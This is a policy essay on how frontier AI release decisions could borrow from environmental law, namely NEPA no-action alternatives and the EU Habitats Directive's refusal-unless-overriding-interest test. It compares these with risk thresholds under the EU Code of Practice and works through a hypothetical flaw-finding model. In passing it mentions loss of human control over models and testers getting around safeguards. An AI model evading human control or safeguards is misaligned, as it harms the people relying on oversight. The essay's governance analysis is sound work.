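The EU's AI Act requires an assessment of how certain AI systems affect fundamental rights. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces this requirement to earlier assessments of privacy and human rights and outlines a template for meeting it. He explains that legislators settled on a standard of "acceptable" risk, tolerating some side effects in return for the future benefits of investment in AI. The checks take place before a product reaches the market, so they can keep a harmful product from being sold.

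Someone applying a standard of acceptable risk can approve a system without asking whether an organisation could do the same job without AI. An assessor could ask that question at the start, before anyone has become attached to the system, and again at the end, once the assessor knows the remaining risks and the cost of the safeguards. A method that looked old-fashioned at the start might then be the better choice.

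*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a review carried out by people outside the team that builds and runs a system. The reviewers interview everyone from the organisation's leaders to members of affected communities, and compare the work with a list of good practices. The review covers every stage from the "value proposition", meaning the case for having the system, to monitoring after deployment. The researchers tried the method on a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They describe their findings as early positive evidence and call for larger and longer studies.

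In this review, whether to have the system is a preliminary question. A reviewer examining the case for the housing tool could ask whether it does better than the agency's previous method. But Kim and colleagues intend the review to be constructive, and the final report recommends improvements to the system. An organisation that requests such a report has probably already decided it wants the system. A developer could still use outside reviewers, since a company that has spent heavily on a model is poorly placed to judge what would happen without it.

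### What a no-action chapter would contain

The outline below adapts parts of these proposals and of the environmental rules to a frontier model, although none of them was written for one.

| Part of the chapter | What the developer would write | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared | No training or no release, and each version it might release | The 1978 NEPA regulations; Selbst |
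| Time horizon | The dates for which it forecasts each future | The Interstate 5 bridge forecasts |
| Harms | Who would suffer under each option, including no action | Selbst; Reisman and colleagues |
| Forgone benefits | What people would lose without the model | Selbst |
| Rivals' expected conduct | Who would offer a similar model, when, and on what evidence | The Council on Environmental Quality's railroad example |
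| Uncertainties | Ranges, missing evidence and unlikely disasters | The 1986 NEPA rule on missing information |
| What would change the conclusion | Events that would make it revise the chapter | Regular renewal, as Reisman and colleagues propose |

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has trained its model that finds flaws in software and is deciding whether to release it. The first option would be not to release it. The others might be to give access to people who maintain important software, to offer a public service with safeguards, or to publish the weights. The developer would state its preferred option in a published draft, as Selbst wanted police departments to do, so that readers would know where to direct their comments.

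A single time horizon would not suit all of these options. Forecasts about competing models may be out of date within months, so the developer might describe the world six months and two years after the decision. That may be enough for a public service, which the developer can close at any time during those two years. Releasing the weights would require a longer forecast, even though it would be poor, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

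The harms of release would include break-ins by people who use the model, but the developer should count only those that would not have happened anyway. It should also list the harms of not releasing the model, such as break-ins through flaws that the model would have helped someone repair. It would cover the break-ins prevented by withholding the model in the same chapter, although under the 2023 NEPA wording they would go in a different one.

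Totals can hide who bears the harm. Reisman and colleagues warn that assessors often describe the effects on a dominant group and overlook or misunderstand those on marginalised people. Their example is a highway in Corpus Christi, Texas, whose environmental assessment failed to anticipate that it would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents later reached a multi-million-dollar settlement. A large bank and a small hospital may both run software with the same flaw, but the bank can probably repair it within days of a warning, while the hospital may take longer. The developer should therefore report the effects on each separately.

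To assess the forgone benefits, the developer would estimate how many flaws the maintainers of important software would find with the new model but miss with their existing tools. To get some of the evidence, the developer could test the new model and the existing one on the same sample of old software, in which experts have already found the flaws, and count how many each model misses. The result would probably overstate the benefit, because maintainers do not have time to repair every flaw they find.

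The developer's forecast of what its rivals will do could determine the result of the comparison, so the developer should present at least two versions of the future in which it does not release the model. In one, a competitor releases a similar model in three months, and in the other, nobody does for two years. If not releasing is better in both, the developer does not need to know which will happen. If the answer depends on what the competitor does, readers will know to examine that forecast most closely.

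The section on uncertainties should separate what the developer could find out from what it could not. For example, the developer could pay skilled testers to find out how easily people can get around the safeguards. It probably could not find out how likely the model is to contribute to a failure of the electricity network, which may never have happened. Under a rule like the Council's 1986 rule, the developer would still have to discuss such a failure if credible evidence supported the possibility.

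The chapter would end by listing the events that would change its conclusion. The developer might write that it would reconsider keeping the model private if a rival published comparable weights, or that it would withdraw a public service if testers defeated the safeguards within a day. A duty that only requires analysis would not make these commitments binding. But if one of the events occurred and the developer did nothing, anyone could cite the commitment it had published.

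Publishing all of this could help criminals learn what the model does well and competitors learn about a product before its launch. Reisman and colleagues argue that a vendor's trade secrets are unlikely to extend to the existence of a system, its purpose or the results of an agency's own assessment. This argument is less convincing for an unreleased frontier model, because its existence may itself be commercially valuable information. The developer could give the full chapter to independent reviewers and publish a version without the dangerous or confidential details. The public would have to trust the reviewers about those details, but it could still read the options, the main estimates and the reasons for the choice.

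### Whether the method suits a general-purpose model

A police department uses the software that Selbst studied for a narrow purpose in one place, so it can describe how it would send out patrols without it. But people use a frontier model to write letters, repair software, study diseases and commit fraud, and the developer does not know who most of them are. Since nobody can list everything that people would do without a new frontier model, critics could reasonably expect a no-action chapter to be either too vague to be useful or full of invented numbers.

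This is a serious objection to parts of the method. Reisman and colleagues want an agency to show that a system will benefit the communities it affects, in light of those communities' own goals. A frontier model affects nearly everyone, and people's goals conflict. Reisman and colleagues also warn against defining automated decision systems so broadly that an agency has to assess the spell-checker an official uses on her notes. The same frontier model might both correct her spelling and help her decide who receives housing. The developer cannot assess the housing use for her agency, which is better placed to do it.

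The developer's own task is smaller than the objection suggests, however, because the no-action alternative includes existing models. If an existing model writes letters as well as the new one, the developer can leave letters out of the comparison. The comparison needs to cover only the tasks on which the new model is substantially better, cheaper or easier to misuse. The developer's tests should identify many of these tasks, and it will also have records of how customers use its earlier models. If it made the comparison before training, it would have to rely on the capabilities it hopes to achieve.

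Selbst recognised a smaller version of the same difficulty. A police department could choose among an almost infinite number of algorithms, since it could always predict something slightly different or collect more data. He would have required the department to study only the reasonable ones, left the number mostly to professional judgement, and relied on the threat of lawsuits to discourage skimpy impact statements. An AI developer could similarly choose a few important uses to study, including those it advertises and those that could cause the most harm. But it could easily pick flattering examples if no court or regulator could challenge its choice.

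The method works least well for effects that build up across many models. Suppose ten companies each release a model, and office workers gradually lose their jobs as a result. Each company could truthfully write that withholding its own model would make almost no difference, because employers would use the other nine. None of the ten chapters would contain an estimate of the models' combined effect. A public body would need to estimate that in a programme-level assessment, which covers a whole line of work before anyone approves the individual projects.

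## The case for refusing a model unless an overriding public interest requires it

A developer that only had to publish a comparison could report that its model would do more harm than good, and then release it anyway. EU habitats law, by contrast, requires authorities to refuse a project that would damage certain protected places unless no less harmful solution exists, an overriding public interest requires the project, and the government makes up for the damage. The EU wrote this rule to protect wildlife, so applying it to a frontier model would extend it far beyond its purpose.

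### Refusal while doubt remains

The European Union's *Council Directive 92/43/EEC* (1992), known as the Habitats Directive, set up a network of protected sites called Natura 2000. Each site has conservation objectives, such as maintaining the number of water birds on a marsh. Article 6(3) applies to any plan or project that is likely to affect a site significantly and is not necessary for managing it. The authority must assess the project's effects against the site's objectives, and may approve the project only after making certain that it will not harm the site's "integrity", roughly the features that keep its ecosystem going.

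"Likely" requires less here than it does in ordinary use. In a 2004 case about cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority must carry out the assessment whenever it cannot exclude a significant effect on the basis of objective information. If the authority still doubts after the assessment that the site will be safe, it must refuse the project. The European Commission's *Assessment of plans and projects in relation to Natura 2000 sites* (2021), a notice advising national authorities, describes the standard as the removal of all reasonable scientific doubt.

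Safeguards can help a project pass only if they are dependable. The Commission expects the assessor to show that they will work and to explain how they will be secured, carried out and monitored. In *Robertson*, by contrast, NEPA did not require a final plan for protecting the deer.

Article 6(3) also requires the authority to consider a project in combination with others. In the Commission's worked example, one part of a plan would destroy 110 hectares of saltmarsh, and visitors drawn by other projects would disturb the birds on what remained. Under a similar rule for AI, the authority would have to assess each company's release together with the others, which would help it identify combined effects that individual no-action chapters leave out.

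The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. The Wildlife Trusts (2026), a group of conservation charities, report that England's protected sites cover one million hectares, or 8% of the land, and that a project affecting one can go ahead only if the assessment shows it will do no damage or the exception applies.

### The exception and its three conditions

As an exception, Article 6(4) allows an authority to approve a harmful project if there is no alternative solution and the project is necessary for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", which can be social or economic. The government must then take all the compensatory measures needed to protect the Natura 2000 network as a whole.

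Compensation is different from mitigation. If a port would damage a marsh, dredging outside the breeding season to reduce the damage would be mitigation, while creating a new marsh elsewhere for the birds would be compensation. The authority can consider compensation only after accepting that the first marsh will be damaged.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidance document on Article 6(4) of the 'Habitats Directive' 92/43/EEC* (2007) says that whoever wants to use the exception must prove that its conditions are met. In the *Castro Verde* case of 2006, the Court of Justice ruled against Portugal over a motorway through a protected area for birds, because Portugal had not shown that there was no alternative. The Commission reads the judgment as requiring authorities to rule out alternatives before they consider the public interest. This order matters because an official who has already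 decided that a region badly needs a motorway may not look hard for another route.

The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had taken a looser view in that case. She saw no fixed order between the two conditions and thought an authority could balance the harm to the site against the public interest instead of always choosing the least damaging alternative. The Commission's guidance requires the least damaging one, but its position on cost has softened. In 2007 the Commission told authorities to identify the least damaging alternative "regardless of economic considerations". In its 2021 notice it allowed them to consider cost after comparing the ecological effects, as long as cost alone does not decide the matter.

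A stricter rule protects priority habitats and species, which the EU considers in particular danger. If a project would affect one of them, the government can justify approving it on grounds of human health, public safety or environmental benefits of primary importance. To rely on any other reason, such as jobs, it must first obtain an opinion from the Commission. The government may disregard an unfavourable opinion, but the Commission can take the government to court if it thinks the project breaks EU law.

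### Where doing nothing comes in

Article 6 does not mention the option of doing nothing. In 2007 the European Commission advised authorities to establish first that a project was needed, and to consider this "zero option" at that point, before looking at other routes or designs. In 2021 it called the zero option crucial because it provides the baseline for comparing the alternatives.

The Netherlands went further in its written guidance. Jans (2010), in *Alternatives and Article 6(4) Habitats Directive*, described a guideline from the ministry responsible for nature that listed the zero option among the possible alternatives, along with other locations, other methods and changes to the project's objectives. But the same guideline required an alternative to leave the developer reasonably able to achieve its objectives, and doing nothing seldom meets that requirement. The two provisions are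 compatible if the authority is willing to question the developer's objectives.

The British position contains a similar tension. Defra's *Habitats Directive* (2012), draft guidance from the UK's environment department, instructed authorities to consider doing nothing, but limited alternative solutions to those that would deliver the same overall objective. An authority following it would have to consider doing nothing, but would usually have a reason to reject it. The government withdrew its guidance on Article 6(4) on 15 March 2021 and moved the information into a broader guide, according to Defra's *Habitats and Wild Birds Directives* page.

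The Commission and Defra both describe projects for which the authorities considered doing nothing and rejected it.

| Project | Why the authorities rejected doing nothing | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Deepening the River Main in Bavaria | It showed how important the shipping objectives were | European Commission |
| Railway between Stuttgart and Bad Cannstatt | It would neither link the two stations nor renovate an old bridge | European Commission |
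| New port at Granadilla, Tenerife | The existing port could not handle the expected traffic | European Commission |
| Replacing an unsafe motorway bridge in Germany | The old bridge would close, and the diverted traffic would do more harm to the protected site | Defra |

At the motorway bridge, the authorities rejected doing nothing because it would be worse for the protected site. In the other three cases, they rejected it because it would not achieve the project's purpose. An AI developer could dismiss non-release just as easily, since keeping a model private will never achieve the aim of giving it to the public.

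This matters less than it would under NEPA, because refusal is already the default for a harmful project in a protected site. The authority can refuse without finding that the zero option is better. If it finds that a harmful port has no alternative but would serve only its owner's profits, it must refuse, even if nobody listed "no port" among the options.

The alternatives condition can still stop a project, depending on how broadly the authority defines the objective. The European Commission says that the objective of a hydropower scheme should be to generate a given amount of renewable energy, so a wind farm could be an alternative. Under Defra's narrower approach, an authority considering an offshore wind farm needed to look only at other offshore wind farms, and one considering a motorway could ignore railways.

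Even the narrower approach has led to refusals. The promoters of a port at Dibden Bay, near Southampton, wanted more berths for large ships, but the British government rejected the project because the assessment had not looked at other ports on the south and east coasts that could have provided the capacity. The government did not count a possible site on the Isle of Grain as an alternative, because nobody had formally proposed a container terminal there.

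In a leading Dutch case from 2003, a province wanted to extend the harbour at Vlissingen for a container terminal beside the Westerschelde estuary. Its stated aim was to strengthen the regional economy, but it had asked only how the harbour could share in the growing container trade. It had not considered other sites for the terminal, or other businesses that might have helped the region. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, found the search for alternatives too narrow and annulled the decision, as Jans recounts.

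### What counts as an overriding interest

The directive does not define "overriding public interest." In its 2007 guidance, the European Commission suggests that the interest should be long-term, since a short-lived economic gain would not normally outweigh lasting damage to nature. A private company's project can qualify, but only if the company shows that it serves a public interest.

The Court of Justice applied this test strictly in *Solvay* (2012), a case about several building projects in Belgium. It held that the mere construction of a company's administrative centre could not be an imperative reason of overriding public interest. It accepted that a private project could qualify in exceptional cases, if its nature and its economic and social context gave it such an interest and there was no alternative.

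In 2019 the Court ruled on Belgium's decision to keep two old nuclear reactors at Doel running for another ten years. It accepted that securing the electricity supply at all times is an overriding public interest. But for a site with priority habitats or species, it held that a government could rely on public safety only if it needed the reactors to avert a genuine and serious threat of an interruption to the supply.

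Dutch courts have also rejected ordinary economic arguments. Jans had a list of 114 Dutch judgments on overriding public interest. The courts accepted regional employment as a reason in principle, but not a small number of jobs in an area with low unemployment. They accepted sustainable energy too, but held that one project of 17 wind turbines was not necessary for an overriding public interest. They were also reluctant to find such an interest when the authority had made little effort to look for alternatives.

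The Commission's opinions on priority sites suggest a more generous standard. The examples in its 2007 guidance include a motorway through a region of high unemployment in eastern Germany, a high-speed railway in France, a reservoir in Spain and an aircraft factory in Hamburg. The German government defended the factory partly by citing skilled jobs and the competitiveness of European aviation. The guidance does not count favourable and unfavourable opinions, so it cannot show how often the Commission objected, but it does show that governments have successfully presented industrial policy as an overriding public interest.

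The Prosper Haniel coal mine is a good reason to be cautious about such claims. Germany argued that continued mining served its long-term energy policy and would help keep European mining technology in the lead. The mine closed in 2018, when Germany stopped mining hard coal.

Lawmakers can also settle much of the question in advance. Under the EU's 2023 revision of its renewable energy law, authorities weighing the interests in an individual case must generally presume that a renewable energy plant is in the overriding public interest and serves public health and safety. The presumption about health and safety is important because these are among the few reasons that can justify harm to priority habitats. Wind farm developers now benefit from a presumption that the developer of the 17 Dutch turbines did not have.

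The presumption does not remove the other conditions. The European Commission had already advised in 2021 that authorities must assess alternatives even where national law has declared an investment to be in the overriding public interest. If lawmakers created a similar presumption for data centres or AI models, a developer would still have to show that a less harmful project could not serve the same purpose. But the developer would no longer have to prove that the public needed the project, which is the hardest condition for a commercial product to meet.

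### A frontier model under each condition

Suppose a law protected the computer systems of hospitals and other essential services, and the developer whose model finds flaws in software needed an authority's approval for each release. If the developer expected 70 serious break-ins a year with a safeguarded public service and 50 without the model, the authority would refuse the public service.

The authority might have to refuse the model even on the more favourable forecast of 90 break-ins without it. Under a rule modelled on Article 6(3), the authority would have to rule out reasonable doubt about that forecast, and nobody can predict accurately enough what criminals will do with a new tool. Most frontier models with serious potential for misuse would probably fail this test. The public-interest exception would then become the normal route to approval, whereas habitats law reserves it for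 unusual cases.

To use the exception, the developer would first have to show that no less harmful option could achieve its objective. Suppose the developer returned to its original forecast of 50 break-ins without the model, and expected that giving access only to people who maintain important software would reduce the number to 45. If the objective was to repair software, restricted access would achieve it with less harm, and the authority would have to refuse the public service. The developer might reply that its objective was to provide a general assistant to everyone. The Dutch court's reasoning in the Vlissingen case would be a good answer, since the province also lost for framing its question too narrowly.

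Other companies' products could also count as alternatives. At Dibden Bay, the promoters should have considered capacity at ports they did not own. By the same reasoning, the authority could refuse a new model if another company's existing model could find the same flaws and had stronger safeguards. A model that a rival was only rumoured to be training would not count, because it would be more like the Isle of Grain.

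The developer's revenue and its wish to have the best model on the market would not meet the public interest condition. Repairing flaws in hospital software would be a much stronger reason to approve the model, but the developer would need evidence that the repairs were important and that they depended on its model. Authorities must interpret the exception strictly, so a general hope that AI will improve security would not be enough.

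Competition between countries would be harder to deal with. When Germany wanted to dredge the River Elbe for larger ships, the authorities considered using other German ports and an international convention to limit the size of ships. According to Defra, they rejected every alternative, partly because the port of Hamburg would lose business if ships went elsewhere. The Dutch government defended an expansion of the port of Rotterdam as a way to keep the port's place among those between Hamburg and Le Havre. Hamburg and Rotterdam compete for some of the same ships, so expanding one port can become a reason to expand the other. AI developers and their governments could make the same argument about each other's models, and an authority that accepted it would find an overriding public interest in almost every release.

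Compensation would come last. The Commission's 2007 guidance says it must address the particular damage and should normally be working by the time the damage occurs. Payments into a general fund do not qualify. The developer might therefore have to pay for security improvements at the hospitals most exposed to the new break-ins, and finish them before release. The guidance also recommends replacing habitat at a ratio well above one to one, because restoration often falls short. A cautious authority might ask the developer to prevent more than 20 break-ins to make up for an expected increase of 20.

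An authority could apply a similar priority rule to the most dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. Jobs, revenue and national prestige would count only if an independent body had first given its opinion. The developer could still argue that the model would save lives, but following the Doel ruling, it would have to identify a genuine and serious threat to health or safety that could not be averted without the model. An epidemic that existing tools could not contain might pass that test, but possible medical discoveries at some unknown date probably would not.

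### The argument for proof before building

The best-known call for proof in advance is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published in October 2025. Superintelligence here means AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and it does not yet exist. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed the statement.

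Like Article 6(3), the statement makes refusal the default and requires those who want to proceed to remove the doubt. It is stricter in that it makes no exception for a project that might be dangerous but serves an overriding public interest. It also makes approval depend on public support, which can differ from the public interest because people may support a technology that would endanger them or oppose one that would help them. But requiring public support would give those who bear the risk a say in the decision, whereas under Article 6(4) officials decide for them which interests are overriding. The statement does not propose this treatment for every frontier model, so someone can sign it and still favour ordinary risk management for the models companies release today.

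The strongest argument for requiring proof first is that a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than a wrongful approval. An authority that wrongly refuses a model can approve it next year, when researchers know more, but if it approves one that destroys the institutions that could control it, nobody will be able to reverse the decision. The developer also profits from the release and knows the most about the model, so it seems fair to make the developer produce the evidence.

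Delay also does permanent harm. If a patient dies because a treatment arrives a year late, the authority's later change of mind does not help them. This weakens the argument for a strict rule where the danger is ordinary fraud or more frequent break-ins, since a government can respond to those after release and society will survive them. It does not weaken the argument much where the danger is a catastrophe from which society could not recover, because the treatment and the model's other possible benefits would then be lost too.

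*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert report published by Germany's computing society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, supports a test before release for quite different reasons. It recommends assessments with "proportionality tests" that weigh a system's social benefits against its environmental harm and the injustice it causes. These tests should be prerequisites for releasing a model, deploying it on a large scale or greatly expanding infrastructure. The injustice includes the uneven distribution of harm, such as pollution near mines and electronic waste in poorer countries while the benefits go mainly to richer ones.

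The report by Schön and colleagues covers the effects of using AI as well as the energy and water it consumes. A petroleum engineer told them that India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation had used AI to choose three drilling sites, and all three produced oil. An assessment of the data centre alone would leave out the emissions from that oil. The report offers little evidence of how common such effects are, because it is based on a literature review and six interviews used only as illustrations. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that the risks are hard to quantify, and they regard this uncertainty as a reason for precaution.

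The report's test is milder than the one in Article 6(4) because weighing benefits against harms would allow a harmful model with large benefits, even if a smaller model could provide nearly all of them. One interviewee, an expert on biodiversity data, came closer to the habitats rule by comparing alternatives, arguing against using an AI query that needed ten times the energy of an ordinary statistical one and added little. The test weighs environmental and social harm, and was not designed for a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a weapon. The report is therefore good support for making release conditional on an assessment of the public interest, but it does not support the whole habitats test or address the dangers that prompted the Statement on Superintelligence.

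### Nothing corresponds to a protected site

Habitats law can be so strict because it applies to particular places. A builder can usually avoid the test by choosing land outside the protected 8% of England, as long as the project does not affect a protected site from a distance. Within a site, scientists know which species they are protecting and can often measure the damage. For example, the Bavarian authorities could report that deepening the Main would destroy 9,460 square metres of a priority habitat.

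People use frontier models everywhere, and no map shows which uses matter. If lawmakers protected everyone from every harm, no developer could remove all reasonable doubt, and the authority would have to consider an exception even for a model that was only slightly better at writing letters. A habitats directive that protected every field and garden in Europe would have had the same problem.

Lawmakers could instead list what they wanted to protect, much as governments list protected sites. The list might include the electricity network, hospital computer systems and the barriers that prevent non-experts from making biological weapons. Each entry would need a testable objective. For biological weapons, the objective might be that a model should not help untrained people get substantially further towards making one than they could with existing tools. A developer could test this with experiments,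 but the results would leave more doubt than a survey showing that no rare beetles live along a proposed road.

A list would leave out harms that nobody had anticipated, which are a large part of the concern about frontier AI. It would also leave out gradual changes, such as a loss of trust in photographs, unless lawmakers could define a condition worth preserving. Habitats law has similar gaps, since a road through ordinary farmland may do more ecological damage than one beside a protected marsh. Lawmakers accepted those gaps in return for strong protection of the places they valued most. An AI law could do the same by requiring published comparisons for most models and applying a strict test to those that threaten something on the list.

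### Harm that nobody can compensate for

Compensation is possible in habitats law because one marsh can often replace another, but even there it is imperfect. The European Commission considered it highly unlikely that anyone could fully restore a damaged habitat and its species to their former state. Offsets for AI's environmental effects have the same weakness. Schön and colleagues cite a warning that these offsets cannot make up for other, localised harms. For example, a company that pays to reduce carbon emissions elsewhere does not help a town whose water supply its data centre has depleted.

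Compensating for harm to people also raises a moral difficulty. Habitats law aims to preserve species and a network of sites, so the loss of some birds is acceptable if others can thrive elsewhere. A developer that paid for better security at one hospital would not be compensating a patient who died after an attack on another. Governments approve roads and medicines that they expect to kill some people and save more, but they justify this by the overall benefit, without claiming to have replaced the people who died.

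A catastrophe that killed most people or permanently disabled their governments would leave nobody able to provide compensation. The consequence for approval depends on how one reads Article 6(4). The Commission treats compensation as one of three requirements the authority must satisfy. On that reading, an authority applying the same rule to AI would have to refuse any model for which it could not exclude such a catastrophe, however strong the public interest. The directive's wording is less clear. It says that if a project must go ahead, the government "shall take all compensatory measures necessary", which could mean that compensation is a duty that follows approval. The authority could then approve the model and leave the government with a duty it could never perform.

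The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better. Under the 2007 guidance, authorities should not rely on compensation without a reasonable guarantee of success, and should seriously consider the zero option when a habitat would take a long time to recover. The case for refusal is stronger when a catastrophe would allow no recovery. But the first reading would prevent an authority from approving a model that offered the best chance of averting a different catastrophe, such as a pandemic. To allow approval of such models, lawmakers could replace the compensation requirement for them with a requirement that the developer show that refusal would leave the public in greater danger than approval.

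## The case that risk thresholds already settle whether to proceed

Under a habitats rule for AI, the developer of a harmful model would have to prove that the public needed it. Developers do not have to prove this today. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model, and go ahead if it passes. If it fails, they hold it back, but they do not have to compare that option with the others at the outset. People who think risk thresholds are enough consider that comparison unnecessary.

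### Why developers set the limit first

A risk acceptance criterion is a standard, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a model's risk is low enough to proceed. Other industries have long used such criteria. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure. An organisation sets its criteria while planning, then analyses the risk and compares it with them. If the risk is too high, the organisation reduces it and reassesses. If the risk is acceptable, the organisation can release the product. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every manufacturer. A company whose airliner meets the safety standards does not have to show that passengers would be worse off without it.

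Risk thresholds have advantages over a no-action comparison. Developers can test what a model does, whereas a no-action comparison also depends on what would happen without the model, which nobody can test. A published limit also makes it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. And because the limit concerns only harm, a developer cannot justify exceeding it by promising benefits such as a cure for cancer, which would count in the model's favour in a no-action comparison.

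The standard an organisation follows partly determines whether it counts benefits. ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which concerns safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues gave priority to the safety guide because frontier AI can endanger lives. Their choice is sensible for finding hazards, but a developer that uses the same definition to decide whether to release a model will leave out what people would lose without it.

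### The EU's Code of Practice, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out this approach in detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups on the Code. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

The chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Every signatory must examine four of these risks and look for others. The four are loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

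Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, the developer proposes its own limit under Measure 4.1. It defines measurable tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be above the model's present level. For cyberattacks, a developer might define one tier as helping a novice exploit known flaws, and the next as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps both acceptable.

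The developer must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Its tests may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may become more capable after the assessment, and users may find ways around the safeguards. A cautious developer might therefore treat a model that is close to a tier as if it had reached it.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. A failed assessment can therefore stop training or internal deployment as well as release. The developer must then withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. These steps give the developer a way to proceed later. It could instead abandon the model, but the Code describes no procedure for deciding to do so.

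Measure 7.2 requires the developer to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to proceed. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, such as the discovery of a reliable way around the safeguards. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. If one of the listed conditions occurs, the developer must update the report.

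The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first. The developer must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore learn little about why a model passed.

Appendix 2 allows a developer to compare a new model with an existing one. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the model scores at most slightly higher on relevant capability tests, and no known difference would materially increase the risk. The developer then has lighter duties. For instance, it need not publish a summary of its report or give outside evaluators free access to monitor that risk.

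This is the closest the Code comes to a no-action baseline, since the existing model would be part of the world without the new one. But it compares the two models with each other, whereas a no-action baseline would compare a world that has both with a world that has only the first. If the new model is just as risky as the old one but costs half as much, more people will probably use it, including more criminals, so total harm could rise.

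The existing model may also be a poor standard. If it was on the market before the EU published the chapter, it can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Meeting these conditions does not show that releasing the model did more good than harm.

### What a comparison with not proceeding would add

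A developer that follows the Code already gathers much of what it would need for a no-action comparison. When it analyses a risk, it looks for information that does not depend on its own model. The suggested methods include studying the capabilities of other models on the market and forecasting general trends. The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. These two cases roughly correspond to the mitigated and unmitigated project, so the comparison lacks only the future with no project.

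The Code uses counterfactual reasoning in places. The chapter does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little. The definition of the weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people, which can only be judged against what those people could already do. The additions below would extend this reasoning to the decision as a whole.

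| Part of the Code | What the developer explains now | What a no-action analysis would add |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.1, background information | Other models and general trends | A forecast of harms and benefits without the new model |
| Measure 4.1, risk tiers | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | How that risk compares with the risk without the model |
| Measure 4.2, the decision | Whether the model passed | Why releasing a model that passed is better than withholding it |
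| Measure 7.2, reasons for proceeding | When the risks would stop being acceptable | When withholding the model would become the better choice |
| Measure 7.3, results | Risk with safeguards, and with full capabilities drawn out | The same estimates for a future without the model |

The change to Measure 4.2 would matter most. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which finds flaws in software, falls below its developer's limit for cyber risk. At present, the developer can write that the tests went well, the safety margin is adequate and the risk is acceptable. With a no-action analysis, it would also have to report that it expected the safeguarded release to add 20 serious break-ins a year, and explain why the release was worth that. If it could not explain this, it would still pass, but the AI Office would know that it had no good reason to proceed.

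The reasons for withholding a model and the reasons for accepting its risk could also change independently. If a competitor released a model that repaired software equally well and was much harder to misuse, the first developer's model would be no more dangerous than before, but the public would lose less if the developer withdrew it. A developer that monitored only the level of risk would have no reason to reconsider.

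Ziosi and colleagues note that in safety-critical industries, a company justifying a release often has to show that it cannot reasonably reduce the risk further. It has to do this even when the risk is already below the limit. But the company would compare its product only with safer versions of the same product, so it could show that no further safeguard was practicable without showing that anyone needed the product.

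Some AI developers use a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for making safety cases for frontier AI as undeveloped. Safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and they cannot rule out unknown dangers, so a polished one could create false confidence. Even a perfect safety case would show only that a model was safe enough, without comparing it to the alternative of having no model.

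### How firmly developers promise to stop

The Code relies on each developer to write a safety framework, the document that sets out its tests, limits and safeguards. In a study first published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the four subject areas between them for the first scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores. A score of 0% meant that a framework did not mention the subject, 50% that it covered it moderately well, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard.

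| Area | Median score | Highest company score | Best practices of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore do far better by copying each other. The combined score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable. The defenders' case depends most on that part of the process.

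Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for describing how they decide whether to proceed. Scores were lower for having a clear policy of halting development when a company cannot make its safeguards good enough. Four companies scored 50% on that criterion, and most of the other eight scored 25% or less.

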